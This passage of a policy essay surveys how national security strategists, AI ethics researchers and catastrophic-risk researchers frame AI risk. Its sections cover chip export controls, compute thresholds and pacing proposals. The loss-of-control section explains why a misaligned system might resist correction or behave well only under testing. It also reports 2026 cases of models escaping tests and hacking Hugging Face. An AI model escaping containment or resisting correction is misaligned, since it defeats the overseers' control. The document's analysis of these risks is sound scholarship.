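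The Trump administration then loosened the controls but kept some limits. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that licences to sell certain chips to China would be denied with case-by-case review. Under one condition, a company may ship no more than half as many of a chip to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United States. The cap still reflects race reasoning, since it aims to keep the United States ahead, but the change was a defeat for the strategists who wanted to deny China the chips altogether.

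Chinese companies that cannot buy advanced chips can rent access to them over the internet from data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the administration tightened the rules on this from 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide companies based in China with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the equivalent of fewer than 800 H100 chips. Data centres that already serve such customers above this limit have 90 days to get a licence.

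The same rule added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because dealers there might pass them on to China. Tang (2026), in *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology*, reported that the rule came amid suspicions that a Singapore-based company had diverted Nvidia chips. The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the controls on model weights. According to BIS (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. BIS is taking public comments until January 2027, so the details may change. The basic policy of denying China free access to the best American chips has now lasted through two administrations from different parties.

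### Securitization

Political scientists call what the strategists did with AI securitization, which means presenting an issue as a security threat so that exceptional measures seem justified. In the theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, someone in authority tells an audience that something valued, usually the nation, may not survive a certain threat. If the audience accepts this, the government can take steps that people would normally resist, such as acting in secret. An issue counts as securitized if the audience believes the threat, whether or not the threat is real.

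Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, analyzed 25 American texts by government bodies, technical experts and the press. They marked passages with codes such as "adversary" and "regulation" and counted which codes appeared together. They distinguished two ways of treating AI as a security matter: threat language, which names an enemy and calls for urgent, exceptional action, and risk language, which describes conditions that could lead to harm and calls for precautions.

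Government documents discussed both militarization and regulation, but in different proportions. The researchers found that a 2019 NSCAI report mentioned China 696 times. "Militarization" made up 10.67 percent of the codes they assigned to it, and "regulation" 3.34 percent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the figures were 1.60 and 20.32 percent. The researchers also found that most technical experts wrote about danger to humanity as a whole. An exception was Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* portrayed China as a threat to the United States, which it cast as representing the free world.

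The counts are a weaker measure of alarm than they appear. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells report that "militarization" made up 43.7 percent of the codes in a paper on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which writes neutral briefings for legislators. That is four times the commission's share, presumably because the paper was about the military. The commission was also told to study defence, while Biden's order covered many domestic agencies. The researchers acknowledge that an institution's mandate shapes its language, and that their evidence on whether the Trump and Biden administrations differed is inconclusive.

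The two researchers conclude that governments should manage AI through ordinary regulation and risk management wherever possible, because threat language makes rivals less willing to cooperate and lets states expand their own powers. They note that Biden's requirement for developers to report on their largest models resembles normal practice in aviation and medicine, and did not need an emergency to justify it. By contrast, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended in 2024 a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. The researchers' conclusion is reasonable, but it rests more on earlier scholarship and argument than on their coding, since counting words in documents cannot show what happened afterwards. Both work at an organisation devoted to global catastrophic risks, so they have their own view about which dangers deserve attention.

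### Strategists who worry about accidents

Not every strategist thinks the main danger comes from being slow. CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), by Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers, argued that national security officials were neglecting AI catastrophes because public debate had split between present-day bias and human extinction. They sorted crises by the level of government needed to respond. Local authorities can handle an emergency and regional authorities a disaster, but a catastrophe demands the highest level of national response and at first overwhelms it. An existential event would leave no state able to respond. Their examples of possible catastrophes were a biological weapon built with AI's help, a financial meltdown that began with AI trading, and an accidental exchange of weapons set off by an AI command system.

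In these cases the enemy may have done nothing. Drexel and Withers traced the danger to the systems' new abilities, their technical faults, the way people fit them into complicated operations, and the conditions in which companies build them. Those conditions included competitive pressure between companies and between countries, so the race was part of the problem. They wanted better testing of models, plans for AI catastrophes abroad, and international measures to prevent them.

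These strategists still thought that AI catastrophes were especially likely to start in China, because the Communist Party was pushing AI development hard, had a record of mishandling crises, and censored news of accidents. They also warned officials not to become so fixated on the worst cases that they gave up on an indispensable technology. This made the accident view easier for a security audience to accept. The emphasis on China also let American readers conclude that they should worry about foreign laboratories rather than their own.

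The paper reflects conditions in June 2024, when Drexel and Withers wrote that deep learning systems did not yet obviously change catastrophic risk significantly in any one field. In July and August 2026, reports described several cases in which a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, had broken out of the limits its testers set and acted against real computer systems. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe these cases in their report on a survey of 111 national security practitioners, 87 percent of whom had worked in the US government or still did, but the respondents had finished answering by 15 July, before the news came out.

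Asked for the top threats from advanced AI, 72 percent of respondents included misuse by adversaries, far more than chose any other threat. Yet their median estimate of the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and among those who answered both questions, 61 percent thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they would accept. On the whole, they preferred caution to speed. The survey's organisers had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and 111 volunteers may not represent the profession. Still, the survey is fairly good evidence that people who work on national security worry more about losing control of AI than official strategy suggests.

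### Does the race frame create the race?

Critics think the strategists are helping to cause the danger they describe. If American officials announce a race, Chinese officials have reason to speed up, and the Americans can then cite China's efforts as proof that they were right. McNamara saw the same thing in the nuclear arms race. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that competing governments may take less care and find it harder to reach agreements. In the most extreme case they describe, a state that expects to lose attacks its rival's data centres before the rival can finish a decisive system.

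The criticism applies especially to chips. Reinsch and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that controls on chipmaking equipment push China to develop its own tools and buy more from other countries, which weakens American leadership in technology.

The usual reply to the claim that American strategists invented the race is that China was already competing. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* maintains that China wanted to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment long before the United States expanded its controls. The NSCAI had likewise pointed to a 2016 Chinese plan to become a science and technology superpower by 2050. This evidence answers the claim but doesn't rule out that the strategists sped up the race, because a government can have an old ambition and still spend much more on it after a shock.

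Results so far do not show whether the chip controls worked. The performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 17 points in 2023 to about 3 in 2026, according to the Stanford AI Index. Critics can argue that the controls failed or even backfired, while supporters can argue that China would be ahead without them. Deciding who is right would require knowing how quickly Chinese companies would have progressed if they had kept buying American chips.

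A better reply is that a selfish measure can sometimes make everyone safer. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, who criticise the race frame, give the example of the United States ending its biological weapons programme, partly to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries. An international ban followed. Similarly, a company that protects its model from Chinese spies also protects it from terrorists. But this argument works only when the thing being guarded would be dangerous in anybody's hands. It doesn't justify measures meant only to keep a lead, and the strategists have proposed many of those.

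## What did catastrophic-risk researchers say the risk was?

Catastrophic-risk researchers said that the gravest danger comes from the most capable AI models, whoever builds them. Strategists worry that China will get such a model first. Catastrophic-risk researchers also worry that an American company will build one and lose control of it, or that one of the company's customers will use it to make a weapon. Some of these harms could be irreversible, since nobody can recall a pathogen after its release. The researchers therefore want governments to act before anyone has been hurt, even though an audit would not yet find any harm.

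Catastrophic-risk researchers' claims are unusually hard to prove. Safety research has to show what a system will not do, even when someone is trying to make it misbehave, while most AI research tries to show what a system can do. Navaie (2026) points out in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that a success rate of 99.9 percent would be excellent in most fields, but the other 0.1 percent could include a catastrophe. Aviation regulators aim to keep catastrophic failures below one in a billion flight hours. They can set that target because engineers have long records of how aircraft fail, and nobody has such records for advanced AI.

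The argument relies heavily on the size of the possible loss. A one percent chance of killing everyone alive today amounts, on average, to about 80 million deaths, and governments spend a lot to prevent far fewer. This holds even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. But the calculation depends on the one percent figure, and researchers have no agreed way to estimate it.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes an "evidence dilemma" for officials. If they act early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait, people may be exposed to serious harm. GovAI is a research organisation that has produced much of the community's policy work.

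### The misuse argument

The case about misuse usually runs roughly like this:

1. A few people would like to kill on a mass scale, and they mostly fail because they lack the skill.
2. A capable general-purpose model can supply the skill, for example by helping a non-expert design a chemical or biological weapon, or by finding flaws in the software that runs a power grid.
3. The developer cannot reliably prevent this. It may not know what its model can do, and users find ways around safeguards.
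4. A single success could do more damage than a society can repair.
5. So somebody should test such models for these abilities before release, and hold a model back if the results are bad.

In 2023 there was little evidence for this risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that set out the community's policy programme, cited an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery program for the most toxic molecules it could find. It proposed more than 40,000, including known chemical weapons. The paper also cited a team that connected a language model to an automated laboratory and found that it would sometimes plan and carry out the synthesis of illegal drugs and chemical weapons. The drug-discovery example fits the paper's proposal poorly, because its definition of frontier models excludes narrow programs like that one. The paper favoured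 more targeted rules for those.

The main objection to the misuse argument is that practical difficulties, not lack of knowledge, stop most would-be attackers. Someone with a list of toxic molecules still has to get the ingredients, make the substance safely, and spread it. If those are the hard parts, a chatbot adds little to what a good library offers. Supporters of the argument reply that a model can also coach a beginner through the practical steps. Testers can partly settle this by comparing how far beginners get with and without a model, which makes the misuse argument easier to check than the argument about loss of control.

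The objection has less force for cyber attacks, which have no laboratory stage. A better objection is that defenders have the same models. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that AI could help defence more than attack, provided that defenders find and patch flaws faster than attackers can exploit them. By November 2026, GovAI was listing the discovery and exploitation of unknown software flaws among the risks that had gone from hypothetical to documented. So models clearly have this ability, but it is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

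### The loss-of-control argument

Here the danger is the system itself, and the case has more steps that people can dispute:

1. Companies will build AI systems that are better than people at some things that confer power, such as planning, persuasion and hacking.
2. Developers do not know how to make sure that a system pursues the goals they intend. They reward behaviour that looks right, and more than one goal can produce the same behaviour in training.
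3. A system with the wrong goals has a reason to avoid correction, almost whatever the goals are, because it cannot achieve them once someone has switched it off or retrained it.
4. Tests may miss the problem, since a capable system could behave well for as long as people are testing it.
5. If such a system does escape human control, people may not get a second attempt.

These steps require a machine to plan well and to have fairly stable goals, but not to be conscious or to wish anyone harm. Sceptics doubt that today's systems, or their successors, will have goals in that sense.

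In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) looked for the assumptions behind such claims. In September 2024 they searched two databases of peer-reviewed research and found 233 entries. After removing duplicates and papers that barely dealt with the subject, they had 81, and at least two of the three read each one.

Many of the papers measured AI against human beings, often by its performance in games and benchmarks. A considerable share assumed that dangerous AI would be conscious, self-aware or autonomous, usually without explaining how it would become so. Calculations were also common. One paper suggested that a certain kind of AI agent could help reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe to about 0.05 percent. Almost nobody discussed the chips, data centres, investment and politics that any such future depends on. Bareis and colleagues think that the calculations give the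 researchers an air of expertise the subject cannot support, and that most of these futures are "wishful worries" that policymakers should not put first.

Their criticism of talk about consciousness is fair to many of the papers, but the argument above doesn't depend on consciousness. Their point about resources is stronger. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper was among the 81, argued that rapid self-improvement would run into physical limits, since hardware progress was slowing and research was becoming less productive. More recently, however, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. This does not rule out a later limit, but it weakens the claim that a limit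 is near.

The sample is also odd. Bareis and colleagues mention an earlier finding that blogs, books and commentaries dominate this debate, but they exclude all of these because they wanted peer-reviewed work. They therefore examined a literature that officials and company researchers may rarely read, and missed white papers such as *Frontier AI Regulation*.

Some real-world evidence for the loss-of-control argument emerged in 2026. OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). As the title indicates, OpenAI then wanted the state law strengthened, though it had opposed it before. The law had not covered the incident, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

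The hack is good evidence that developers cannot always contain their models, even during a safety test. It is weaker evidence that a model will resist correction for the sake of lasting goals of its own, because a model can break out of a test just to finish its task.

### From Bostrom to the extinction statement

People have worried about catastrophic risk from AI for about as long as the field has existed. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the idea to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned that machines were coming closer to dominance as they became more efficient. The present community began to form in the early 2000s, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed much of its theory. In a 2013 article, Bostrom argued that preventing existential risks should be a global priority, partly because extinction would also prevent future generations from being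 born. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* applied this reasoning to AI.

Many readers of Bostrom came from the effective altruism movement. Some of them adopted longtermism, the view that influencing the far future is a moral priority. Longtermists usually say that future lives matter as much as present ones and that there may be vastly more of them. Bareis and colleagues describe them as thinking that possible future lives are worth more than present ones, but most longtermists would object to that wording.

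In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried put large sums into the movement's causes through the FTX Future Fund, which closed when the FTX exchange went bankrupt that year. The community survived, helped by steadier money from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also paid for policy staff.

The public heard from the community in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. In March the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No leading laboratory did. The Institute asked in the letter whether people should "risk loss of control of our civilization". In May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics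 and nuclear war.

The May statement contained no demand, which probably explains the range of people who signed it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, could endorse it without having to stop anything. Critics such as Bareis and colleagues see self-interest here, since talk of an all-powerful product attracts attention and raises the value of the companies that make it. This may well be true of some signatories, but it doesn't fit Geoffrey Hinton well. Hinton, a pioneer of the technology, had left Google that same month to speak freely about the dangers.

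In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, something hardly any head of government would have done six months earlier. In November the British government held a summit on frontier AI at Bletchley Park.

### How the community built a field

The most detailed account of how the community works is by Shazeda Ahmed, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang of CITP, Princeton's centre for research on technology policy. They studied its epistemic culture, focusing on the places where members produce and share knowledge.

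Online forums and career advice bring people into the field. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forums. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive make the work feel urgent. The community's research papers define the technical problems, and prize competitions pay newcomers to work on them.

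Ahmed and colleagues found that these practices reinforce one another. Someone can learn about the problem, train for it, publish on it and find a job without much contact with people who doubt its importance. Members then move into companies, universities and policy organisations and keep contributing to the debate. Ahmed and colleagues worry that this culture has fused moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and that officials on both sides of the Atlantic turned to it for solutions before outsiders had evaluated those claims.

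Researchers in most academic fields recruit students, circulate drafts among friends and give each other prizes. Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left the AI ethics community out of their analysis, so their study can show how the safety community sustains itself but not whether it is more closed than its rivals.

Some other evidence also suggests insularity. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a separate intellectual ecosystem whose builders escaped academia's baggage but may have lost some of its strengths. One of those strengths is checking by outsiders. Navaie examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim. The sample was tiny and coded by one person, but the statistical upper limit on the share of papers citing such checks was about 28 percent, so the practice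 is unlikely to be common. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations.

### Tests and promises

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to set safety standards, make developers disclose what they were building, and enforce compliance, possibly by licensing the most advanced models. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. The word "could" matters because a rule that applied only to models already known to be dangerous would come too late.

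The plan centres on dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers try to get a model to do something dangerous, such as planning a chemical synthesis or breaking into a computer, and outside experts repeat the tests. Testers also check whether the developer can control the model. A safety framework commits the developer in advance to releasing the model freely, releasing it with safeguards, or withholding it, depending on the results.

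When an AI agent fails a test for dangerous capabilities, the result is hard to interpret, because standard evaluations limit how much computation the agent may use. *More compute, more capability*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that when researchers raised those limits, agents' measured ability rose and they solved harder tasks. A reassuring result may therefore mean only that the testers stopped too soon. An alarming result is much more informative, because the model has done the dangerous thing.

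*Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors. Four worked at OpenAI or were affiliated with it, and others came from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. A licensing system could suit large companies, which can afford the paperwork better than small ones. But the paper said self-regulation was unlikely to be enough, and it discussed giving a public authority power over its authors' employers.

### Why 10^26 operations?

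A regulator cannot run these tests on every model, so it needs a quick way to decide which ones to examine. Anderljung and colleagues suggested starting with models trained with a very large amount of computation. This idea relies on scaling laws, the finding that models improve in a fairly regular way as developers train them with more computation and data.

Computation is also easy to count. A developer can work it out before training starts:

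$$C = N \times r \times u \times t$$

Here $N$ is the number of chips, $r$ is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, $u$ is the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and $t$ is the training time in seconds. If 32,000 chips that can each perform $10^{15}$ operations per second, roughly the speed of an H100, run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about $10^{26}$ operations in total. Few companies could afford that in 2023, so a rule with this threshold would not apply to universities and small firms.

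The exact threshold reflects timing more than science. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations. Anderljung and colleagues thought that existing models did not yet pose severe risks to public safety but that the next generation might, which implies a threshold somewhat above GPT-4. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set it at $10^{26}$, while the EU chose $10^{25}$ for its AI Act. Nobody had shown that danger starts at either figure. The threshold was a first filter, and the white paper itself warned that good data and new algorithms could also produce a leading model.

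A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse filter in two ways as the technology improves. In an older CNAS projection, the cost of training a model of any given ability falls about a thousandfold in five years. Part of such a fall comes from better chips, which make each operation cheaper, so more models cross the threshold. Part comes from better methods, which reduce the number of operations needed, so capable models can stay below it. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, far more than the handful the regulator expected.

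Better methods are the more serious problem, because they let dangerous models fall below the threshold. If the operations needed to reach the same ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that needed $10^{26}$ operations in 2023 would need about $4 \times 10^{24}$ in 2026, below even the EU's threshold.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that had advanced the frontier. The next day, a LessWrong user noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that the figure includes the later stages of training, so Anthropic had not simply moved the computation to those stages. The user thought the low figure was very bad news for proposed international agreements,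 which assume that inspectors can find every cluster of chips big enough to matter.

Another forum member, Vladimir Nesov, gave a reason not to be alarmed. Because the claim was only about "most" models, Anthropic's strongest ones could still have used more than $10^{26}$, and matching them with the newest methods may still take about that much computation. If so, the threshold covers the strongest models but misses those just below them, which are still very capable. Kaplan also still regards computation as perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

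### What to limit instead

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text before the company trains it further to be useful. A lower loss means a better model. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

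Loss has the advantage of reflecting better methods as well as more computation. But Kaplan notes that it does not reflect later training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A company could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make its model far more capable.

*How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes limiting all the computation a company spends on improving its models, including on experiments. Companies would have an incentive to relabel that work as safety research, so the definition errs on the side of counting harmless projects.

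The community agrees less about how far to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, replied for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would need Chinese agreement.

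Lifland therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to hold China back. Most of this fallback resembles the approach of the strategists who designed the chip controls.

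## Are the three groups epistemic communities, and how separate are they?

When a catastrophic-risk forecaster such as Lifland falls back on the strategists' plan for holding China back, it is fair to ask whether there are really three groups. Haas's four features help here, because people can want the same policy for a while without sharing the beliefs that would keep them together when circumstances change. Cross adds that an epistemic community does not simply exist or fail to exist. It can be weak or strong, and the more cohesive ones should have more influence. So each feature gets a grade:

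| | National security strategists | AI ethics researchers | Catastrophic-risk researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | Shared: the security of the United States and its allies | Shared: justice for the people who bear the harm | Shared: avoiding irreversible disaster |
| Causal beliefs | Partly shared: a rival's lead is dangerous, but they disagree about whether racing is too | Shared: people's choices about data, purchases and ownership produce unequal harm | Partly shared: very capable models are dangerous, but by several routes |
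| Tests of validity | Weak: good data on chips and trade, little on intentions | Mostly shared: audits, case studies and testimony | Partly shared: evaluations for misuse, mainly argument for loss of control |
| Policy aim | Mostly shared: keep a lead and deny rivals the means of catching up | Mostly shared: enforceable rights, with a split over bans | Partly shared: test the strongest models, with a split over halting them |
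| Verdict | A coalition with a small epistemic community inside it | An epistemic community that also admits non-experts | An epistemic community on testing, less so on the rest |

AI ethics researchers best fit the definition of an epistemic community. They agree that harm comes from decisions people make when they choose data, buy systems and profit from them. When they argue about a tool like COMPAS, they accept one another's calculations but disagree about what to do next. Many have since turned from auditing products to challenging the power of the companies. Their audits were correct when they did them, so this shift doesn't show that they are an interest group, which would keep lobbying after its premises failed.

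They fit less well in another respect. According to Haas, professional training and tests of validity set members apart and keep other people out. DAIR deliberately rejects that barrier in its research philosophy. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) reports that DAIR wants people from affected communities to take part from the first idea to publication, and wants researchers to pay them. This probably makes the researchers better informed about some harms, but it also makes it easier for officials to mistake them for campaigners.

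### Do the strategists share tests of validity?

The strategists have clear values and a fairly clear aim, but they lack an agreed way to find out when they are wrong. The chip specialists are an exception. Trade data show who buys lithography machines, and anyone can count the companies that make them, so another strategist could have checked the argument about chokepoints for mistakes. The arms controllers were in a similar position when they studied how many bombers would survive a surprise attack.

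Most of the strategists' other claims concern what China's leaders want and what they would do with a lead. Haas distinguished guesses about other people's intentions from the kind of information that epistemic communities supply. Some of the best evidence on intentions is also secret, so outsiders cannot check it.

The two sides of the argument over export controls lack shared tests for whether the policy works. Critics and supporters each explain the shrinking gap between American and Chinese models in a way that fits their own position, and the think tank CSIS has published both sides. A group with shared tests would have agreed in advance on what result would count as failure.

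Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from bureaucratic bodies, which act largely to protect their missions and budgets. Many strategists work or used to work for the defence establishment, and a race with China strengthens the case for giving it more money. They may be sincere, but their beliefs also serve their interests. In 2020, Belfield reported doubts about whether the experts on military AI were coherent enough as a group to repeat what the arms controllers had done.

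Sabatier's term "advocacy coalition" fits the strategists better than Haas's "epistemic community" because the group includes officials and company executives as well as analysts. The chip specialists among them look like an epistemic community, which may help explain why their idea spread furthest.

### Do the catastrophic-risk researchers agree on causes?

Ahmed and colleagues call the AI safety field an epistemic community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, and the field does have its own body of ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that 63 percent were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence, the claim that almost any goal gives a system reason to resist correction, and 58 percent were unfamiliar with scalable oversight, meaning ways of supervising systems whose work people cannot easily check.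 Respondents who knew these concepts tended to worry more. The paper suggests that sceptics may not have read the literature, but the causation could also run the other way, since people who think a worry is silly seldom read about it.

The researchers agree less about how a catastrophe would happen. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which put a question from a survey of experts to AI models, uses a list of four causes drawn up by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues:

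- Malicious use, in which someone uses AI to do harm deliberately.
- An AI race, in which competition pushes companies or armies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them.
- Organisational failure, such as an accident at a developer with a poor safety culture, a stolen model, or managers who suppress their staff's concerns.
- Rogue AI, in which people lose control of the system itself.

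Each cause suggests a different remedy. Restricting access to a model might stop a terrorist but would do nothing about a careless laboratory. A better safety culture would not help much if every company felt it had to launch first. The causes can interact, and many researchers worry about all four, so the list does not divide researchers into factions. But it matters which cause a researcher puts first, because someone who puts the race first will think the strategists' remedy adds to the danger.

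Similar estimates of the danger do not produce similar policies either. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20 percent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's of 10 to 25 percent. The paper proposes that governments jointly prevent companies from building superintelligence too early, while Amodei rejects even a pause.

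Catastrophic-risk researchers have better tests of validity for misuse than for loss of control, because testers can at least measure how much a model helps a beginner. For much of the rest, according to Navaie, they rely heavily on trust and reputation, and Navaie proposes a code that would make them document their claims and open them to outside checks. Ernst Haas, who brought the concept of epistemic communities into international relations, thought that members should believe in tests of reality from outside the community. His son Peter thought it was enough for members to agree on tests among themselves, and doubted that outsiders could always judge them. The researchers meet Peter's standard fairly easily but are far from meeting Ernst's.

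Experts in AI ethics have related problems. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) reports interviews with specialists in AI safety and ethics, several of whom complained that benchmarks do not measure what they are meant to, particularly when they are meant to measure harm to people. One said that "the studies we need for AI policy are non-existent yet".

### Three manifestos

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared one text from each of three camps. For the existential-risk camp, they chose *The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt or strictly limit the development of superintelligence. For critical scholars, who largely overlap with the AI ethics researchers, they chose DAIR's research philosophy. The third text was *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Oldenburg and Papyshev asked what future each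 text describes, who wins and loses in it, what part science plays, and how much choice people still have.

MIRI expects superintelligence to wipe out humanity unless governments build an "off switch", while Andreessen expects abundance unless governments interfere. DAIR expects technology to keep deepening inequality unless the people it harms gain control of it. Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three deterministic because each text presents the future as more or less fixed and its own programme as the only way to change it. They think this narrows the choices that officials consider.

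This reading is fair for MIRI but more strained for DAIR, whose text treats technology as something people can reshape or refuse to build. Nearly everyone who campaigns for anything predicts that things will stay bad without action, and that prediction alone is not determinism. One text per camp is also very little evidence about groups whose members disagree this much.

The third camp, the accelerationists, also differs from the strategists. Andreessen trusts markets and treats regulators as the enemy, whereas the strategists want the state to license chip sales, fund research and direct a national plan. The two groups can unite against a mandatory audit but disagree about whether Nvidia should be allowed to sell to China. Oldenburg and Papyshev see both strands in the second Trump administration's 2025 order on American leadership in AI, but acknowledge that they cannot explain how such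 ideas reach policymakers.

### Is the divide between ethics and safety false?

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas call the split between "Ethics" and "Alignment" a false binary in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (2024). In the stereotype, the "Ethics" camp cares about bias today and thinks the problem is social, while the "Alignment" camp, a caricature of the catastrophic-risk group, cares about future extinction and thinks the problem is technical.

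They give several reasons to reject the division into two camps. Both groups blame competitive pressure and weak accountability, think that technology companies don't take responsibility seriously, and support many of the same policies. Many people combine views in ways that fit neither stereotype, and others, such as security professionals and open-source developers, belong to neither camp. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) makes a related case about the name of the field and argues against a sharp boundary between catastrophic harms and other harms.

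However, Bristow and colleagues also identify real differences, mainly over how likely AI is to escape human control. The alignment side thinks developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while the ethics side thinks the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future. The alignment side also tries to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while the ethics side gives priority to those who are worst off now. So the binary is a poor way to sort people but a reasonable way to describe two beliefs, and more civil debate alone would not resolve the disagreement over likelihood.

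The three groups are often impolite to one another. Bristow and colleagues withheld some of their references and the names of people who commented on their drafts because the subject was so sensitive.

### Who writes papers with whom

Co-authorship gives a less personal measure. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched for a list of safety and ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. They classified papers that matched only safety terms as pure safety, those that matched only ethics terms as pure ethics, and the 9.5 percent that matched both as mixed.

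They then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two of these papers and found that 83.1 percent of ties linked authors in the same camp. If authors from two camps of similar size had chosen co-authors without regard to field, the figure would be about half.

That is strong evidence of separation, but the study classified 51 percent of these authors as mixed, meaning that they had matched terms from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also report in-group shares of 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. These shares imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics for every 100 ties between the two, so 491 of every 591 ties, or 83.1 percent, would be within a group. The three figures are therefore consistent with a calculation that had only two kinds of author, which would mean that it either left out the mixed half or assigned each of them to a side.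 In both cases, the headline number hides the people who work on both subjects.

Two other results are weaker than they look:

- The best-connected 1 percent of authors lay on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between the camps, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few brokers. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9 percent. Most of the effect comes from a few people who write with a great many colleagues.
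- Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9 percent of safety-ethics pairs could reach each other, compared with 21.5 percent under random labels. Yet only 15.0 percent of ethics-ethics pairs could. Ethics is a scattered field, and by this measure its members are no farther from safety researchers than from one another.

"Safety" is also a broad label in the study, and includes work on stopping chatbots from producing harmful text, which many people do without any interest in extinction risk. The study leaves out preprints, company reports and forum posts, where the catastrophic-risk group does much of its writing, so 83.1 percent may well understate the gap between that group and the ethics researchers. The study also does not include the strategists.

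### Does talk of extinction distract from present harm?

The two groups argue most heatedly over attention. A June 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Critics on the ethics side say that talk of extinction draws regulators, academics and funders away from people whom AI is already harming. They also think it suits companies, which can call for rules on hypothetical future models and avoid rules on the products they sell now. Bristow and colleagues report that the critics see the other side as better organised, recruiting more students and placing more people in influential positions. Some on that side deny this imbalance.

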